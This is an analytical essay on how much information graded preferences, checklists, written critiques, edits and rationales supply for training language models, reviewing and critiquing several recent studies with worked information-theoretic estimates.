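Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected graded comparisons instead of separate scores. Their annotators picked the better of two chatbot responses and then entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they didn't actually pay. For part of the data, the annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement rather than in dollars.

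Whitfill and Slocum chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, a ratio that doesn't hold between a 5 and a 1 on a five-point scale. People also know how to use money without training. To make amounts comparable across annotators, the researchers divided each annotator's figures by that annotator's standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care.

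The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling chatbot responses, judged the pairs one at a time, and no two of them judged the same pair. They said that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than picking a winner. If that is right, a graded judgment at 70 percent agreement would carry enough extra information to justify the added time, even if grading raised the standard deviation of the noise by 40 percent.

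On a small separate set of pairs, the annotators' "congruence" was about 67 percent. If this is the share of pairs on which they picked the same winner, each pick carried 0.26 to 0.34 bits, a typical amount. The congruence figure doesn't measure whether they would have agreed on how much better the winner was, so ρ is unknown.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the picks alone, then used both to predict the amounts for held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had 56 percent lower squared error, which is indirect evidence that the amounts contain a signal. The comparison favours that model because it was trained to minimise this error. The other model was trained with ordinary DPO, which does not fit the differences it produces to the scale of the annotators' payments, so its squared error could be large even if it ranked the pairs well.

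### Choosing between models

Grading is most clearly useful when a developer has to choose between models that each do better on different prompts. Suppose one model avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another writes slightly better replies to two casual questions. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but most developers would want the first.

Whitfill and Slocum tested this with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge the models as a whole. Annotators gave picks and amounts for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on the picks.

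The two methods chose differently in only 48 cases. The method using amounts was right in 44 of them and the method using picks in 16. These total 60 because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, the method using amounts was right 32 times and the method using picks 4 times.

That advantage is clear, but the test favored the amounts, because the annotator who judged the two models overall had just put a price on each of the three differences and could have simply added up those prices. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which makes the size of the advantage less certain.

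A second experiment used simulated labels from a reward model that scored pairs of responses. One language model learned from the exact difference in scores, and another learned only from which score was higher. The model trained on score differences achieved 50 percent higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that graded labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many.

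The experiment can't support that inference for human labels, because the simulated amounts contained no errors. The simulated picks had no errors either, which put the second model at a disadvantage, because picks without noise carry almost no information about the size of a difference.

The third experiment used the real amounts and ordinary chatbot training, and the gains were much smaller:

| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on amounts |
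|---|---|---|
| Prefers the response that the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

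The model trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which is the pattern grading should produce. But guessing would score 50 percent on the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response people preferred. The results are also weak evidence for any particular gain because they depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the model. With one value, the scores in the first row were 50 and 65 percent, and with another, both were 34 percent, well below guessing.

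### Can order alone be enough?

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only preference labels can always find the model a developer would like best. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first giving the better medical answer and the second the better poem. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers the first model, while one who cares more about poetry prefers the second. Both agree on which medical answer and which poem are better, so they would record the same labels, however many they collected. A training method that uses only these labels must therefore give both developers the same model, even though they prefer different ones.

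The proof shows what is impossible when labels have no noise, but the Bradley–Terry model relies on noise to estimate the size of a difference from how often annotators choose each answer. If the developer who cares about medicine also chose more consistently between medical answers, the two sets of labels would differ and the proof wouldn't apply. The proof therefore doesn't settle what can be learned from inconsistent annotators.

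Whitfill and Slocum give three reasons to doubt that vote frequencies can supply the missing information. One is that frequency measures how obvious a difference is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The votes look the same in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same reward difference. This objection is sound, and collecting more votes doesn't answer it, because the model measures differences in units of the annotators' noise.

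They also point out that real datasets usually contain only one vote per pair, so nobody can observe the frequencies. This is less persuasive, because a reward model can still pool single votes across similar pairs, as in the simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues.

Finally, they argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of payments, while the actual distribution is more peaked with thinner tails. This misreads the model, which uses the logistic curve to describe how an annotator's choice varies for a given reward difference and assumes nothing about how reward differences vary from pair to pair. A dataset with many close pairs would give a peaked distribution of payments even if every choice followed the model exactly.

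So order alone is enough when the obvious differences are also the important ones. Otherwise a developer needs something like a payment, a rating of importance or a rule that gives some prompts more weight. A weighting rule doesn't require grading every pair. A developer who knows that medical errors matter more than style could give medical prompts more weight and keep collecting plain preference labels, although this wouldn't separate a serious medical error from a trivial one.

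### "Slightly better"

In practice, most graded labels are words. Llama 3's annotators could label a response "marginally better", "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that training dropped the close pairs and merged the top two levels, although annotators had spent time on all four.

Liu and colleagues instead give each annotator's answer a value between 0 and 1. If "slightly better" has the value 0.75, the reward model's penalty for that pair is 0.75 times the penalty for a win by the first response plus 0.25 times the penalty for a loss. To make the values meaningful, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the first response.

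They prove that unbiased graded labels have a statistical advantage over binary ones. Labels are unbiased if the average value annotators give a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. A binary label is like a graded one with extra noise. If "slightly better" is replaced by the toss of a weighted coin that records a win 75 percent of the time, the average stays the same, but the toss adds noise. Graded labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee on the error for new pairs, though not necessarily a lower error.

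How much grading helps depends on how annotators use the scale. Suppose 70 percent of the population prefers the couplets to the looser poem. Binary labels have a standard deviation of 0.46 around the true share. If all annotators chose either "the same" (0.5) or "slightly better" (0.75), unbiased labels would have a standard deviation of only 0.10, and each would be as informative as about 20 binary labels for estimating that share. But annotators who always chose the extreme levels could also be unbiased, and then grading would add nothing.

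The first case is demanding because an annotator who loves the looser poem would have to set that aside and estimate what others think. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, where the average of 787 guesses was one pound off. But the competitors could see what they were estimating, whereas an annotator would have to predict other people's preferences. The 75 percent figure may also be too high for how people use the words. In the study that repeated pairs after three days, people who had called an answer "slightly better" chose it again only 59 percent of the time, though this result comes from few pairs.

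Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on labels with five levels were more accurate than those trained on three or two, including on kinds of data absent from their training. They also tested labels equal to the true share. Making those labels requires knowing the share in advance, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about what people can report.

### Checklists

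A developer can avoid most of the trouble with scales by asking many yes/no questions about one output. *MKA*, Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), uses an average of 71 criteria per task, such as whether a report gives the right figure within a stated tolerance. For 50 tasks, three experts independently judged whether an AI model's output met each criterion. Any two of them agreed 99.8 percent of the time.

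Guessing at the same pass rates would have given about 58 percent agreement, so chance doesn't explain the result. The choice of criteria explains much of it. Singh and colleagues kept only criteria with high weights, to focus on facts, quantities and structure, and removed some that outputs easily passed. They say near-unanimity is to be expected for objective checks like these. The tax examinations also broke answers into small statements, but graders could give partial credit and often disagreed. Breaking up a judgment therefore isn't enough to produce high agreement unless each part has a clear answer.

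Adding up the bits would again be misleading, because the criteria overlap. About 66 percent of the criteria in the study were passed, so a reliable verdict has an entropy of 0.93 bits, and 71 verdicts would provide 66 bits if they were independent. But nearly 30 percent of the criteria in the benchmark list others as prerequisites, and one misread drawing can cause several failures. The bits are also about whether the output meets the criteria, which only partly determines which output an expert would prefer.

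Much of the information may also be available without an expert. An automated grader matched the experts' majority verdict on 96.2 percent of criteria. Once a developer has the automated verdict, the experts' verdict adds only about 0.23 bits per criterion, less than a typical preference label carries.

Whoever writes a checklist has to make the hard judgments, including what counts and how much. When the business-school annotators each wrote their own lists, they often gave the same answer different scores. Experts spent three to eight hours per task assembling files, solving the task and writing criteria, but a developer can reuse the list for every output on that task. Patel and colleagues note that a checklist doesn't penalise false or unsupported claims that no criterion covers, so an output can pass every item and still contain an error that an expert comparing two outputs would notice.

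## What a written judgment adds

An expert who writes a judgment can mention anything, including faults that aren't on any checklist. The one-bit limit on preference labels doesn't apply to a 50-word critique because there are enormously many possible critiques of that length. But a critique can have high entropy and still add little about quality that the developer didn't already know.

### The entropy of a critique

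In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had someone guess a text one letter at a time. With the previous 100 letters in view, the guesser got the next one right on the first try 80 percent of the time. From results like this, Shannon estimated that English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and lists later estimates of up to 1.77.

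English words average 4.5 letters, so a 50-word critique is about 275 characters long with spaces. By Shannon's bounds, its entropy is roughly 165 to 360 bits.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) replaces the human guesser with language models, which give a probability for every possible next piece of text. With 100 characters of context, the models' entropy estimates are within Shannon's bounds, and they keep decreasing up to about 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues suggest this may be because a model gradually identifies the kind of text. If so, the entropy of the wording would be less than half a bit per character once the kind of text is clear.

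The figures for long contexts are more relevant to a critique, because its reader has already seen the request and both outputs. At half a bit per character, 50 words would still have an entropy of about 140 bits. The figures are averages for web pages, though, and critiques may be more predictable.

### Wording and content

Most of those 140 bits encode the choice of words. "A gives the adult dose to a child" and "the first answer would overdose a young patient" are worded differently, but a developer learns nearly the same thing from either.

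How much a critique's text adds depends on what the developer wants to know. If the only question is which of two outputs is better, the answer has at most one bit of entropy, so no critique can carry more than that about it. When annotators agree 70 percent of the time, a label already carries 0.31 bits, which leaves at most 0.69 for the text to add. The text can add most of that if the developer can check its claim. For example, if looking up the correct dose leaves only a 1 percent chance that A is the better answer, the developer has 0.92 bits in total.

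The limit is much higher if the developer also wants to know what is wrong, which "B is better" doesn't show. Suppose the two answers have 40 sentences in total, each equally likely to contain the worst fault. An expert who always names the right sentence supplies log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. An expert who names the right sentence 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, supplies about 3.5 bits.

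The remark about the dose shows which difference between the answers mattered, so it also applies to other outputs. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that two options usually differ in many ways, and a choice doesn't show which difference was responsible. Suppose the answers differ in 20 ways, ten in favour of each, and each difference is equally likely to have decided the choice. Even an error-free label for B only rules out the ten that favour A, which is one bit. Naming the deciding difference supplies log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. At 0.31 bits per label, a developer would need about 14 labels on well-chosen pairs to learn as much.

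None of this adds information if the language model in training would have detected the overdose anyway. The critique is most valuable when it describes something only the expert could see, or shows that the expert considers a familiar fault decisive.

### How many comparisons one statement replaces

The relevant bits in a real critique are hard to count, because that requires knowing how likely an expert would be to write the critique under each view they might hold of the outputs. A more practical measure is the number of pairwise comparisons that would improve the result as much as the critique does.

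*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a search problem. A decision maker wants the best settings for a system, such as the thicknesses of five structural parts of a car, but can't write a formula for what makes them best. In each round, a program tries several settings and shows the results, such as the car's mass and two measures of crash safety. The decision maker then answers a question about the results in ordinary language. A language model uses all the answers so far to label pairs of results, and a statistical model fitted to those labels chooses the next settings to try.

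Kobalczyk and colleagues compared one written answer per round with either 1 to 16 comparisons or 1 to 16 exact scores. Averaged over ten tasks, one answer did as well as 8 to 16 comparisons or scores, and its advantage was clearest in the first few rounds. They attribute this to the broader scope of a written answer, which can specify which measures matter most and in which direction, while a comparison concerns two particular results.

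Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, played the decision maker in the experiment, and no people took part. Its prompt described the true scoring formula, listed the exact score of every result, and included an instruction not to reveal the formula. The model therefore had a more precise account of its preferences than any expert has.

The text method also had an advantage because each run opened with a fixed message about the decision maker's goal, which the other methods could not use. In four of the ten tasks, this message gave a separate numerical target for each measure. The table compares three tasks that share the same system and differ only in the scoring formula, which suggests how much this information mattered. It shows the best true score found so far, from 0 to 1, with two answers, comparisons or scores per round.

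| Opening message | After round | Text | Comparisons | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal value of each measure | 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gives a threshold for each measure | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Asks for every measure to be close to 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The text method kept a large lead only in the task where the opening message nearly revealed the formula. In the other two tasks, the method using exact scores had caught up by round eight. When Kobalczyk and colleagues extended the runs to 16 rounds, the methods without text generally caught up with the text method and sometimes overtook it.

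Written answers from human experts could replace more or fewer comparisons than they did in the simulation, where the comparisons contained no errors. At 70 percent agreement, a developer needs about 2.5 times as many labels, so 8 to 16 comparisons would become 20 to 40 if the written answers stayed equally good. But the answers would probably be worse, because human experts don't have a formula to consult and may leave out what matters most to them.

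Another of their experiments is closer to judging chatbot answers. The program searched for the settings that made a language model write the best news summaries. In one version, each round produced summaries of three articles under four settings, and a language model wrote a short critique for each article. The three critiques did about as well as all six possible comparisons between the settings, so each critique was worth about two comparisons. The test could hardly have shown a higher rate, because there were no more comparisons to make, but it doesn't support a rate of 8 to 16 when the outputs are text.

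Whether a written answer is worth collecting also depends on how long the comparison takes. In Christiano et al.'s study, contractors compared two clips in three to five seconds, so a sentence that takes 30 seconds to write would have to provide as much information as 6 to 10 comparisons. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison, and OpenAI used their written justifications to sort the models' failures. If writing down the main reason adds five minutes to an hour's work, it has to add only about 8 percent to the information in the label to justify the extra time.

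### Reasons attached to preference pairs

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds a written reason to each pair in two public preference datasets and trains language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on up to 12,000 pairs from each. The DPO loss already rewards the model for preferring the winning response, and the method adds a second term that rewards it for giving the text of the reason a high probability.

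GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses against those of a model fine-tuned on example responses but not on preferences. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to beat that model about 60 percent of the time, while 3,000 pairs were enough when training included reasons. In direct comparisons, models trained with reasons eventually beat the DPO models more than 60 percent of the time on both datasets.

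However, a language model wrote the reasons, so the threefold saving doesn't show that people's reasons carry three times as much information as their labels. The model, which in the main experiments was the same one the researchers then trained, saw the request, both responses and which one had won. By the data processing inequality, a reason produced from those materials alone can't contain anything about the annotator that the label doesn't.

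The reasons must therefore have helped the model use information it already had. The lengths of its answers fit this explanation. Orca's winning responses averaged 784 characters and its losing ones 978, so the labels already contained evidence that shorter answers were better. Yet the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons. Many of the reasons included praise for conciseness or directness, which may have made the pattern easier to learn.

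General reasons like these worked faster than detailed ones about the particular request and response, although both beat ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons share features across many pairs. Detailed reasons from experts might do better, because an expert could point out a fault that the model had missed, but this experiment had no experts.

Just and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but it is hard to apply to expert critiques. They prove a bound on how much worse a model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. The bound gets looser as the reason becomes harder to predict from the choice, so anything the reason adds to the choice counts as irrelevant detail. But the remark about the child's dose is useful because nobody could predict it from the fact that B won.

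Wojtowicz and colleagues tested reasons with people in two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and one on films (449 participants). Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three reasons a program had inferred for it, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each reason, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale.

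For moral dilemmas, this feedback raised accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, while keeping or removing reasons made no detectable difference. The feedback helped most when the program had seen few choices, as it did in LILO.

Features chosen by a language model, without information from any participant, made a larger difference. The model named ten features that matter in each domain, such as moral integrity or humour. Fitting preferences to those features instead of ten random ones raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random features are a weak baseline, and ten features chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well as the language model's for films. Still, when a system that uses written reasons does better, much of the gain may come from a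 language model's general knowledge of what people care about.

### Critiques and edits

An expert can also correct an output directly. If the expert changes "10 ml" to "5 ml" and leaves the rest alone, the original and the edited version form a preference pair with only one difference. The label on that pair identifies which change mattered, which a label on a pair with 20 differences would not. The correction is therefore useful even to a developer who trains a reward model only on preference labels.

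*HelpSteer3* (2025) collected both kinds of judgment from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions. Some annotators described in writing how helpful a response was, and separate groups then edited the response to follow that feedback. The researchers trained one model to write feedback and another to make edits. A third model drafts a response to a user's request, the feedback model criticises the draft, and the edit model revises it.

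The researchers report state-of-the-art performance for this system and further gains from generating more drafts, feedback and edits. This is evidence that critiques are useful training data, but it doesn't show how many comparisons would be as useful as one critique. The system also uses more computation per request, which could account for part of the improvement.

Having one person write the feedback and another make the edit also gives a rough test of the feedback. If the editor can't infer from the feedback what to change, a reward model probably couldn't either. But a skilled editor might fix a fault that the feedback didn't mention, so a good edit doesn't prove that the feedback was good.

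### How the information is lost again

A standard reward model learns only from the two outputs and the choice between them. Critiques stored in another column of the dataset don't affect the trained model, however good they are, so each judgment still supplies only a label's worth of information.

Most methods use a language model to interpret the text, and the model may misread it. In three of LILO's tasks, the model's labels matched the true preference 85 percent of the time in the first round and over 90 percent later. If its errors were random, a label with 85 percent accuracy would carry 0.39 bits about the true preference. LILO produced 64 labels per round in its main experiments. Their information can't simply be added up to 64 × 0.39 = 25 bits, because all the labels come from the same few sentences and a single misreading can affect many of them.

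A model can also apply a remark too widely. An expert who writes that one answer is too long may not want every answer to be shorter. A model might learn from the dosage remark to prefer lower doses in general, when the expert meant only that the dose should suit the patient.

A language model may also fill gaps in the text with its own assumptions. In two of LILO's tasks, the opening message asked only to keep conditions within "my thermal comfort preferences". A model can make a reasonable guess at what most people find comfortable, and Kobalczyk and colleagues found that methods that relied entirely on a language model often started well when the measures had familiar meanings. Such guesses are useful if the expert is typical, but otherwise they may replace the preference the developer wanted to learn.

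A developer can check for this by running the interpreter without the critique, or with a critique of a different pair. Any accuracy that remains comes from the model.

### Reasons that did not drive the choice

Two experts may both prefer answer B, one because answer A recommends an overdose for a child and the other because A sounds cold. Their labels agree, but they may disagree on the next pair if one answer sounds cold and the other gives the wrong dose. Written reasons can reveal this difference if they are the experts' real reasons.

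The reasons annotators give may often not be their real ones. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons for preferring a response they had rejected. An annotator's approval of a suggested reason is also weak evidence that the reason is real. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could keep or remove inferred reasons clearly preferred the resulting profile of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, although the profile with reasons predicted their choices no better.

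In the example with 20 differences, if a reason identifies the decisive difference 70 percent of the time and a random other one otherwise, it carries 2.2 bits instead of 4.3. That is still as much information as about seven labels at 70 percent agreement, but only if the developer allows for the errors.

Training on bad reasons can make a model much worse. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each one described a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1 percent of contests against the model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of each reason, the resulting model won 10 percent. They didn't compare either model with ordinary DPO, but the model trained on the original reasons beat DPO by a far smaller margin, which suggests that irrelevant reasons are worse than none.

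A reason that someone invents after choosing can still be useful. If an expert writes "A gives the adult dose to a child" and this is true, it counts against A even if the expert chose B for its tone. Looking at the poems can't confirm a reason like "I preferred the couplets for their rhythm", because it is a claim about the expert. A developer can test either kind of reason by changing only the feature that the expert named and asking the expert to choose again. If the expert still prefers B after the developer corrects the dose in A, the dose wasn't the only reason.
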